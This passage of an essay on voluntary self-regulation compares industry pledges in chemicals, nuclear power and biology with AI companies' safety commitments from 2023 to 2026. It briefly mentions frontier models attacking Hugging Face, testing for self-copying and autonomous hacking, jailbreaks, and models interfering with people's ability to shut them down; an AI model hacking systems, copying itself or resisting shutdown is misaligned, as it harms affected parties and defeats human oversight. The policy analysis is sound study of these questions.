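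A penalty can change the outcome. Suppose a company that breaks its pledge has probability *p* of being caught and loses *F* if it is. The expected penalty is then *pF*, so keeping the pledge is more profitable once *pF* is more than 2. With a 25 percent chance of being caught, *F* must be more than 8, which is a company's annual profit when every company in the industry keeps its pledge. With an 80 percent chance, *F* only has to be more than 2.5.

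The companies also compete year after year. If the rival notices the breach and stops testing too, the company that broke the pledge gains 2 once and then loses 3 every year. Fear of this could lead both companies to keep the pledge without any outside penalty. But the rival must be able to see the breach, and a company that expects to win the whole market by releasing first won't care much about losses in later years.

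Now suppose a third company never signed and never tests. It takes 3 from any company that spends a month testing, but only 1 from a company that skips testing and can match its speed. Two signatories that keep the pledge now earn 5 each, and one that breaks it alone earns 9. The gain from breaking the pledge has doubled to 4, so if the chance of getting caught is 25 percent, the penalty must be more than 16 to deter this. If the outsider took 5 from each company that tests, the signatories would earn 3 each by keeping the pledge and 4 each by giving it up together.

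If signatories can also leave without consequences, penalties that apply only to members will not stop a company that wants to release early, so leaving must have consequences too. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Policing pollution* describes the classic solution, which is to impose the code on the minority of companies that would otherwise benefit from everyone else's restraint, although the agreement is then no longer entirely voluntary.

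### What can make a breach costly

A damaged reputation is the most obvious penalty for breaking a voluntary agreement, but companies in an industry often share a reputation. Favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30 percent to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990, a decade in which a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Industry polls found that most of the public didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. A shared reputation gives an industry a reason to write a pledge, but a company that breaks the pledge bears only part of the damage.

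Buyers and insurers can put financial pressure on a particular company. Ford has required its suppliers to obtain certification to an environmental standard, and an insurer can charge more for a badly run plant. Executives at other companies can embarrass a lagging company or offer it help. Governments can threaten to legislate. Regulators in Japan and Europe have used the threat of stricter rules to get companies to join voluntary programmes (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011).

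Companies in the same industry have trouble directly punishing each other for breaking a joint agreement. Competition law often restricts such penalties because cartels use them to enforce their prices. Two AI developers that agreed to delay their releases and fine whoever went first might therefore face a legal challenge.

### Joining for cover

A pledge that is easy to join and hard to check will appeal to companies with bad records, because they gain more from looking like everyone else than companies with good records do. This is called adverse selection. Moral hazard arises after a company joins, when it makes less effort because its membership protects it from criticism.

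In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox looked for both problems in Responsible Care, a programme the main American chemical trade association adopted in 1989. Members had to follow six codes containing more than 100 management practices. But each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

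The researchers used the toxic-release reports that American factories must file with the government. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry.

Companies that polluted more than predicted were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, which is consistent with adverse selection. So were large companies and those with well-known names, which had the most to lose from the industry's reputation, so hiding poor performance wasn't the only reason to join. Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. This difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies, partly because few companies joined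 or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. The study found no sign that members improved faster, but it doesn't establish that Responsible Care made any company worse. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half.

In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) re-examined the question using data on 3,278 plants up to 2001 and tried to correct for the fact that companies chose whether to join. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list this study and the earlier one among those that found voluntary programmes counterproductive. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also studied accidents and found that they fell at members' plants. The results may differ because an explosion destroys the company's own property, while pollution mostly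 harms other people. The programme began to require independent certification of every member in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

Outside checks may explain why ISO 14001, another voluntary programme, has a better record than Responsible Care. ISO 14001 is the International Organization for Standardization's standard for managing a company's effects on the environment. Like Responsible Care, it prescribes procedures without requiring particular results. But certified facilities usually pay an outside auditor, and setting up the system and having it audited costs from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility. That is a lot to pay for a company that only wants to look responsible, especially when the auditor may uncover violations.

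In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 American facilities, 151 of which had joined a voluntary environmental standard by the end of 2001. Facilities with middling records of complying with air-pollution law were the most likely to join, and those that always or never complied were the least likely. Potoski and Prakash estimated that joining reduced the time a facility spent out of compliance by about 25 days a year.

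Most of that estimate comes from a statistical correction for the kinds of facility that chose to join, so it depends on whether the researchers made that correction properly. Before the correction, certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4 percent of the time and the others 12.5 percent, a difference of only about four days a year. Their second study, *Covenants with weak swords*, found that certified facilities also cut their emissions more. *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance*, by Nemati, Zheng and Hu, found a narrower benefit among makers of transport equipment. Certification reduced on-site toxic releases only at the tenth of sites that released the most, and did not reduce off-site releases.

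Potoski and Prakash think audits discouraged members from shirking, although they had no direct evidence of this. The benefit they measured was better compliance with the law, which depends on regulation being in place. They don't claim that the standard could replace regulation or would work if regulation were weaker.

### Ethics washing

Critics of AI ethics worry that a whole industry can engage in "ethics washing", which means using ethical language or voluntary codes to look responsible and avoid binding rules. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made this charge in 2019 about the European Commission's expert group on AI, of which he was a member. He had helped to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, but the group's final guidelines dropped the term. Metzinger said that industry was organising ethical debates to delay regulation.

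A pledge made to avoid regulation can still be honest, since an industry that solves a problem voluntarily removes the need for a law, to everyone's benefit. A stronger sign of dishonesty is that companies praise a voluntary rule while fighting a binding version of it. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling found that the American oil industry's main trade association had for years resisted a requirement that every offshore operator have a complete safety management system, and favoured voluntary practices instead. Many companies in the industry already worked under such systems in the North Sea and Canada. The American requirement came only in September 2010, after the blowout that destroyed the Deepwater Horizon rig.

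Electric utilities opposed regulation of coal ash, a toxic waste, and adopted a voluntary action plan. The federal environmental regulator held back from regulating it. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. Either a better plan or the regulation the utilities had opposed might have prevented the spill.

Both cases show the danger of a pledge that persuades a legislature to drop a law. If companies keep the pledge mainly because they fear that law, dropping it removes their main reason to comply, even if nobody intended this. Motives are also hard to judge from outside, and some AI developers have asked for regulation. Observers can learn more from what a company does when its pledge becomes expensive, or when someone proposes to make it compulsory.

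### Peer pressure with a regulator behind it

American nuclear utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. INPO has no legal authority over its members and relies on peer pressure, as GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) explains. (GAO audits federal agencies for Congress, and the NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.)

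The Deepwater Horizon commission described how this worked around 2010, when INPO had 26 member utilities with 66 sites. Every two years, a team of about 20 people, many on loan from other utilities, spent two weeks at each site. Once a year, INPO's president met privately with the 26 chief executives and revealed every site's grade, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Any executive whose site had a 4 had to explain it immediately.

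Utilities had money as well as pride at stake in their INPO grades, because their mutual insurer saw the grades and charged well-run sites less. No utility had ever left INPO. One that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight from elsewhere, and would have risked losing its cover.

INPO could also bring in the regulator. Starting in December 1984, its inspectors reported widespread problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where employees were sleeping on the job. The owner's response didn't satisfy INPO, and the NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. INPO later convened a panel that condemned the owner's restart plan as seriously flawed, and several top executives lost their jobs.

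In the 1980s a typical American reactor produced about 63 percent of its maximum possible output and shut down automatically about seven times a year. Output later reached about 91 percent and the average reactor had no automatic shutdowns, according to figures from INPO's head in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. We can't tell from these figures how much of the improvement was due to INPO, because every utility joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the NRC also demanded changes after Three Mile Island.

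King and Lenox repeat an explanation from Joseph Rees, who wrote a book about the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). He pointed out that few companies were involved, regulation limited competition between them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". By this explanation, the utilities gained less from cutting corners and faced worse consequences if INPO caught them.

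INPO keeps its reports secret. Its officials told GAO that publishing them would make utilities less candid with inspectors, which seems likely. But on about 12 occasions in two years, the NRC decided not to issue a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately, so the public may not have learned of the problems. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices anyway.

*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers by April. One of the others said it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework. An accident at a startup would hurt the whole industry, but the startup has less to lose than a company with a fleet of profitable reactors. Meanwhile, the NRC's chair has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify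 inspecting plants less often. That culture developed while companies feared the regulator, and fewer inspections could weaken it.

### A pause that scientists kept

Biologists once kept a voluntary agreement without inspectors. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they understood the risks. Scientists everywhere observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, the conference centre that later hosted the Future of Life Institute's meeting on AI. They agreed, though not unanimously, to resume the work under strict guidelines.

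The meeting led to guidelines from the US National Institutes of Health in 1976, as the Embryo Project Encyclopedia recounts. The institutes funded much of the country's biomedical research, and laboratories had to follow the guidelines to keep that funding. Companies that took no federal money were not bound by them.

*Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) uses this history to argue that scientists can regulate themselves. The history does show that researchers can stop promising work when they are worried enough. But the pause had to last only seven months before the conference, and it covered specific experiments that few laboratories could do. Academic scientists also work to publish, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have revealed the breach, so anyone who broke the pause was almost certain to be caught. An AI company, by contrast, can sell a chatbot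 without telling anyone how it tested the product.

Most participants at Asilomar didn't know how much money was at stake. A patent application on the technique was pending, and one man who knew about it kept quiet because the news would probably have wrecked the meeting, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025). The patent eventually brought two universities and the two main inventors about $255 million. Agreeing on a pause might have been harder if everyone had been thinking about the money.

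### What voluntary rules do well

Companies can often act faster than legislatures. The nuclear utilities had INPO, their safety institute, running within a year of the Three Mile Island accident. American offshore drillers got their compulsory safety systems almost two decades after British ones, though this was because the industry fought the rule. Passing a law also doesn't guarantee that anyone enforces it. Between 1996 and 1998, inspectors checked fewer than 1 percent of America's 122,226 large regulated facilities for all three main types of pollution.

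Industry also has expertise that governments struggle to hire. INPO matches industry salaries and borrows working engineers, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) puts INPO's budget at about $110 million a year. The Deepwater Horizon commission thought regulators were unlikely ever to match the oil industry's knowledge. It praised American aviation, where engineers employed by manufacturers such as Boeing can approve technical data on the government's behalf. These engineers know the product best, but they are also under the most pressure to approve it. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, congressional investigators blamed the accidents partly on excessive delegation to Boeing.

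The best argument for voluntary rules is probably that they leave room to learn. A law requiring companies to test companion chatbots would have to set the length of the tests, and nobody can yet justify one. Under voluntary rules, one company could try two weeks and another three months, and they could compare what each test missed. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) avoids checklists because it doesn't want utilities to do only what is listed, and it circulates lessons from its inspections without naming the site. Voluntary rules can also ask for more than the legal minimum. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island wanted the nuclear industry to set and police its own "standards of excellence" as well as obey strict regulations.

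AI companies can learn from one another only if they share their results, including embarrassing ones. A company that discovers its chatbot isolates teenagers has a reason to keep the finding to itself. Unless someone can require companies to report such findings, the industry will learn mostly from its successes.

### Conditions for success

King's later work gives three features of effective programmes, which Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* sets out. They draw on outside pressure, such as the threat of regulation, they have impartial checks, and they give members a forum for revising the rules. The game and the cases above suggest a slightly longer list. A voluntary agreement is likely to hold if:

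1. the rule is specific enough for someone to tell whether a company has kept it;
2. people who don't answer to the company check often enough to have a good chance of finding a breach;
3. a regulator, insurer, buyer or funder will act on what they find, so that a breach costs more than it gains;
4. nearly every company that could cause the harm takes part, and leaving is expensive;
5. each member loses heavily when another one fails; and
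6. members can revise the rule as they learn, but no company can drop it alone when it becomes inconvenient.

INPO met nearly all of these conditions in its first decades, and Responsible Care in the 1990s lacked the second and third. The list is based on a handful of industries, so it is only a guide. Some conditions can make up for the lack of others. For example, the biologists' pause needed no inspectors because publication would have exposed any breach.

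Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in that only a few companies can build the most capable systems, and a disaster at one could bring regulation on all. But most American nuclear utilities in the 1980s had a regional monopoly, so a careful utility didn't lose customers to a careless one. AI developers compete for the same customers, often with products released weeks apart. They probably have more to gain from breaking a pledge than the utilities did, so it would probably take a larger penalty or a higher chance of detection to make them keep it.

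## What AI companies pledged and what they did

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the White House, the industry's first major pledge to a government. Eight more companies joined in September, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, and Apple followed in July 2024.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Each company promised to:

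1. red-team its models, which means deliberately trying to make them do dangerous things, with help from outsiders as well as its own staff;
2. share information about risks with other companies and with governments;
3. protect the weights of unreleased models from theft;
4. encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, for example by paying them a bounty;
5. develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can recognise them;
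6. publish what its models can and can't do, and which uses are appropriate;
7. prioritise research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy; and
8. develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as climate change and cancer.

The eighth commitment goes beyond avoiding harm but requires little. A company could arguably meet it by funding one project on cancer detection, even if its other products harmed people.

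The July text covered only models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4. Read literally, it did not apply to the models of a company that stayed slightly behind the leaders. In September the White House changed the text to cover models more powerful than the company's own best one. Other wording hid disagreements between the signatories. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* points out that the companies promised to release model weights "only when intended", without explaining how they would decide. Meta, which let anyone download some of its most advanced models, could therefore sign the same sentence as companies that thought this was dangerous.

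Nobody had the job of checking whether the companies kept their promises, and only the sixth commitment required them to publish anything. A year later, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* described compliance as patchy. The pledge mentioned testing whether models could copy themselves, but Microsoft and Meta did not appear to do this. Meta said it tested for autonomous hacking, which could be a first step towards self-copying. OpenAI's bounty programme excluded problems with its models, and the programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked the companies' safety work, said the pledge's wording was so vague that even programmes with these gaps arguably complied.

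### Scoring the White House signatories

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies. They broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken from the wording of the pledge. For example, the seventh commitment produced four indicators: empowering trust and safety teams, advancing safety research, advancing privacy, and protecting children. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents, as of the end of 2024, showed it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. The researchers didn't use news reports or leaks. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363. The whole team settled the rest.

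OpenAI came first, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83 percent), and Apple came last, with four. The average was 53.3 percent in the published paper's results section, 54 percent in its abstract and 52 percent on the journal's web page. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

These figures measure what the companies disclosed, so they don't show that the companies kept about half of their promises. A company that stored its weights on isolated machines and watched for employees trying to copy them would score zero on weight security if it disclosed neither precaution. It would get full marks if it described its precautions publicly and then neglected them. The companies had promised to protect their weights, not to describe how, and a detailed description could help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but at least one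 company had met each of the three security indicators, so they think the others could have disclosed more without making theft easier.

The method can also be too generous. Companies averaged 92 percent on marking AI-generated content, but half of the 16 didn't make audio or image models, so they had nothing to mark. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI got every point for red-teaming, but Transformer, citing the Washington Post, reports that the company rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in a week and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

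Each indicator also counts equally. A company that left its weights unprotected but met every other indicator would score 90 percent.

The results on information sharing are more useful, because they distinguish joining a forum from sharing information. All 16 companies got a point for taking part in a forum where they could share information, since they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Seven could show that they belonged to a forum that shared information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the institute access to their models.

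The study can't establish how much the pledge changed the companies' behavior. Every company published its models' capabilities, but it would have done that anyway to attract customers. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety. Membership may have helped them, or they may have had more staff to write reports. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed to compare the signatories' conduct with that of similar companies that hadn't signed, or with the signatories' own conduct before 2023.

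Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges specify what counts as success, give different tasks to different kinds of company, and require public evidence of compliance. They suggest that companies could publish a report six months after signing. This would make it harder for a company to claim that it did the work but never mentioned it.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a developer's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them.

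The 16 original signatories came from more countries than those of the White House pledge. They included Zhipu from China, Mistral AI from France, G42 from the United Arab Emirates, and Samsung and Naver from South Korea. The number of signatories later rose to 20, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable model startled the industry in January 2025, was not among the original 16.

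In ETO AGORA's text of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the central promise is that each company would set thresholds at which a risk became intolerable and, in the extreme, would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below them. Each company chose its own thresholds and could change its approach later, as long as it published the change and its reasons. That permission covers all eight numbered paragraphs of the pledge, so a company could arguably withdraw even this central promise if it explained why.

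The companies could also withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk or reveal more commercial secrets than the benefit justified. Under the seventh commitment, quoted in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025), they were still supposed to give more detail to trusted bodies, including their home governments "as appropriate". Each company would presumably decide what was appropriate.

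It is easy to check whether companies kept their pledge to publish a framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* assessed frameworks from 12 companies in 2025, so most of the largest developers had published one, though several signatories had not. The frameworks scored from 8 to 35 percent, which was poor by the assessors' standards. The assessors calculated that a company could reach 52 percent just by adopting the best practices already in other companies' frameworks.

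A developer could meet the deadline without accepting any limits, as Elon Musk's company xAI did. In February 2025 it published a draft that applied only to unspecified future models. It promised a revised version within three months but did not publish the framework until August.

Google had a framework but was slow to publish evidence that it was following it. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but published the model's safety documentation only weeks later, when people were already using the model. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company in an open letter of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google had described the early release as experimental. It could dispute the charge because the commitments didn't specify how soon after a release a company had to report its tests.

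### How developers changed their safety frameworks

The Seoul pledge left each developer in charge of its own framework, so the wording of those frameworks matters more than that of the pledge. Some developers have since tightened their frameworks, but the most demanding promises have become weaker.

Anthropic kept an expensive promise in May 2025. Its Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that its new model, Claude Opus 4, could do this, but couldn't rule it out, so it released the model with the stronger safeguards. These included filters to block help with such weapons and tighter security for the model's weights.

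Eight days before the release, however, Anthropic had made the security standard easier to meet by dropping the requirement to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as employees who already had access to the systems that process the weights. In Wang and colleagues' study, Anthropic had been the only company to disclose a programme for dealing with insider threats. A company can have such a programme and still doubt that it would stop a determined employee, so narrowing the promise may have been honest. But a standard doesn't constrain a developer much if the developer can change it a week before it applies.

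OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The new version still tracked risks from biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but it dropped persuasion, which the company planned to handle through other policies. It also allowed OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and that lowering its requirements wouldn't meaningfully add to them. It would also have to announce the lower requirements and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

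This clause is understandable, since a safeguard on one company's model prevents less harm if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But the clause also lets the least careful developer weaken everyone else's promises. If a second company had a similar clause, one reckless release could lead both to lower their standards, even though neither had planned to.

Google DeepMind's framework contains a similar reservation. The February 2025 edition described its measures as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that Google might not adopt them if other developers didn't. In September 2025, though, Google added harmful manipulation, meaning a model's ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and the risk that a model might interfere with people's ability to direct it or shut it down. Google started tracking manipulation as a severe risk five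 months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. Both companies had signed the Seoul commitments, which let them choose which risks to track.

The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic published the third version of its policy. In the original, from 2023, Anthropic had promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. In the new version, it no longer made that promise unconditionally. It also separated what it would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do, and put some of the most demanding safeguards in the second group. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

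This is the prisoner's dilemma from the companion-app example, in which a company that tests its product loses customers to one that doesn't. The argument may be right, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it also had competitors. The promise became harder to keep as the models approached the point where it might apply. In return, Anthropic said it would publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases. Outsiders can check much more easily whether a report has appeared than whether a company's safety measures have fallen behind, but publishing a report does not itself halt training.

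Vague wording can also make it hard to tell whether a developer has kept its framework. Also in February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing it without safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the framework required for such models. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. OpenAI had written the sentence, and it was also the one to interpret it. (California law now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so such disputes can have legal consequences.)

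In these documents, the promises that companies weakened were mostly those that could make them fall behind competitors, such as promises to pause or to keep strict safeguards when competitors don't. The commitments they added were mostly about testing and reporting, which put them at less of a disadvantage. This is a small number of documents from a few companies, but the pattern is what one would expect from their incentives.

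### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

By the summer of 2026, it was clear that frontier models could cause harm before release. On 29 September, two months after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page agreement, known as both the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that Trump had adopted "super intelligence" as a general term for AI.

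The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Some later reports list SpaceX instead of xAI, which it had bought. Microsoft and Amazon had signed both of the earlier pledges but did not sign this one.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four points. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking into systems or accessing them in unintended ways;
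2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who also assesses whether the controls work; and
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The 2023 pledge called for companies to test their models. This agreement also calls for someone to check the tests and for someone senior to receive the results. Those measures could have helped the two OpenAI employees whose warnings about monitoring went to executives who had a release date to meet. Under the agreement's fourth point, the people running the controls would report to directors who are supposed to be independent of those executives. But the agreement doesn't require the directors to delay a release.

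The pledge also sets no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. A company that broke its promise would be acting wrongly, as the phrase implies, but would not owe a fine. Trump also praised the companies' "self-policing" and said it was very hard for anyone to come in and examine such complex models. If he is right, the third point will be difficult to carry out, because an auditor would have to examine the companies' controls.

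Opinions differ on the agreement's value. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, published by the Brookings Institution, Wheeler (2026) objects that the agreement lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, says that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the risks.

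Wheeler's objection is strongest against the first two points, which companies can satisfy with controls and checks of their own design. An external auditor could correct for this, but only with enough access and a standard to audit against. Pascal's claim that nothing else can reduce the risks seems too strong. Certification to the environmental standard ISO 14001, which usually involves a paid outside auditor, was followed by somewhat better compliance with pollution law, though pollution was already regulated. Whether Londono is right depends on what Congress does next. The signatories accepted that putting the measures into law might eventually make sense, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the agreement "a start". If Congress uses it as a first draft of legislation, it will have been useful even if companies comply unevenly. If Congress delays legislation because of it, the agreement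 could do harm, as the electric utilities' voluntary plan for coal ash did.

The original agreement had no deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that on 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed to add them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" convene the independent board committee to review compliance.

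These dates make the pledge easier to check. In January, anyone will be able to see whether a company has announced a roadmap, though they may have to rely on its word that it has a monitoring team. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, still calls the accord "nonbinding", and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards, so an auditor who starts on time may at first have nothing definite to audit against. The roadmap is the only item a company has to announce, so a company could meet every deadline without the public learning what its auditor found.

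None of the deadlines had passed by early December, so nobody could yet say whether the companies had kept this pledge.

### The Dumfries House Principles

A day after the companies accepted those deadlines in the United States, several of them were at Buckingham Palace for the launch of a much less specific document. King Charles had brought AI leaders together in September at Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a charity that organises discussions on international affairs, then developed ten principles in confidential talks with the participants and published them on 4 December 2026. Constantin (2026), in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, paraphrases them roughly as follows:

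- AI is an essential engine of human progress.
- It must serve people and the environment.
- Caution at the frontier is common sense.
- Whoever holds power over the technology should have to answer for it.
- People must remain responsible for the decisions that matter most.
- The principles apply to the physical world as well as the digital one.
- AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design.
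- People should share its benefits and burdens fairly.
- It can and should create more fulfilling work.
- It can and should widen access to education for young and disadvantaged people.

Reports differ on whether the companies signed the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, cites the BBC and lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the "signatories". The New Statesman, a Ghanaian newspaper, reports in *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026) that Nvidia, Google and Microsoft "agreed" to the principles. But the Ditchley Foundation, which published the principles, doesn't name any signatories in its announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). It says participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon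 and other companies contributed to developing the principles.

Other accounts are closer to Ditchley's. Writing for the King's Foundation, D'Cruz (2026), in *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published*, thanks the people who attended the summit and "contributed to" the principles' development. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), says that Ditchley developed the guidelines "with" the companies. The safest conclusion is that these companies helped to write the principles and that some of their leaders praised them. There is no good evidence that any company signed them.

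The difference matters because a company can help draft a document without promising to follow it. An employee of a White House signatory can tell a manager that the company promised to hire an auditor, while an employee of a company that contributed to the Dumfries principles can only say that its representatives helped write them.

Even signing the principles would not have bound anyone to much. Ditchley says that they don't aim to prescribe a system of regulation and offers them as values and limits for judging choices. They set no deadlines, and no one checks compliance. Breaches of several would be hard to detect. A developer could test a model for one week or six months before release and describe either as cautious. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who attended the launch, was more specific, calling for "an order of magnitude" more resources and talent for research on safety and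 security, according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). A company could measure that increase in its own budget, but the principles as reported don't include it.

The principles cover more of the duty to benefit society than the Joint Commitment, which is about controlling dangerous models. They include fair sharing of benefits, better work and wider education, which a developer could pursue even if its models never endangered anyone. But the principles don't specify how much revenue a developer should give up for these aims, or who should decide what is fair.

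Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said in Ditchley's announcement that engineers must now put the principles into practice. In his view, this includes being clear about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, from design to decommissioning, and being able to intervene when something goes wrong. George Osborne of OpenAI said in the same announcement that people building AI have a responsibility to make sure "safety sets the pace of progress". OpenAI's executives had taken a different view when they answered the two employees' warnings about monitoring.

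## Technical standards and international agreements

The auditors that companies hire under the Joint Commitment could judge the companies' controls against technical standards. Standards bodies, which are mostly private, publish these documents to specify how companies should make, manage or test a product. Companies can usually ignore them, but a voluntary standard can become hard to ignore in four ways.

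### How a voluntary text gains legal force

A law can refer to a voluntary standard. Texas's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developing an AI system with the intention of encouraging people to harm themselves. A company that discovers a violation through internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with a recognised risk framework, such as the one from NIST, the US standards institute. Compliance is voluntary, but a company that doesn't comply gives up this defence.

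A law can also presume that companies comply with it if they follow a certain standard. The European Union calls this a presumption of conformity and applies it to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. For example, EU law requires toys to be safe, and a toymaker that meets the relevant harmonised standards doesn't have to prove separately that its toys are safe. A toymaker may use another method, but must then show that it makes the toys safe. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards are part of EU law, in a dispute over crushed stone that had damaged a building in Dublin.

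Courts can use a standard to decide whether a company was careless. Suppose a parent sues a companion-app company for negligence. An expert witness could show the jury IEEE's 2026 recommended practice on AI that imitates empathy, and point out that the company had trained its chatbot to prolong conversations. The jury could still find that the company took reasonable care. Following common practice doesn't always protect a company either. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held a tugboat owner responsible for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to pick up weather warnings. Few tugs had them, but the court said that a whole industry can lag behind what reasonable care requires.

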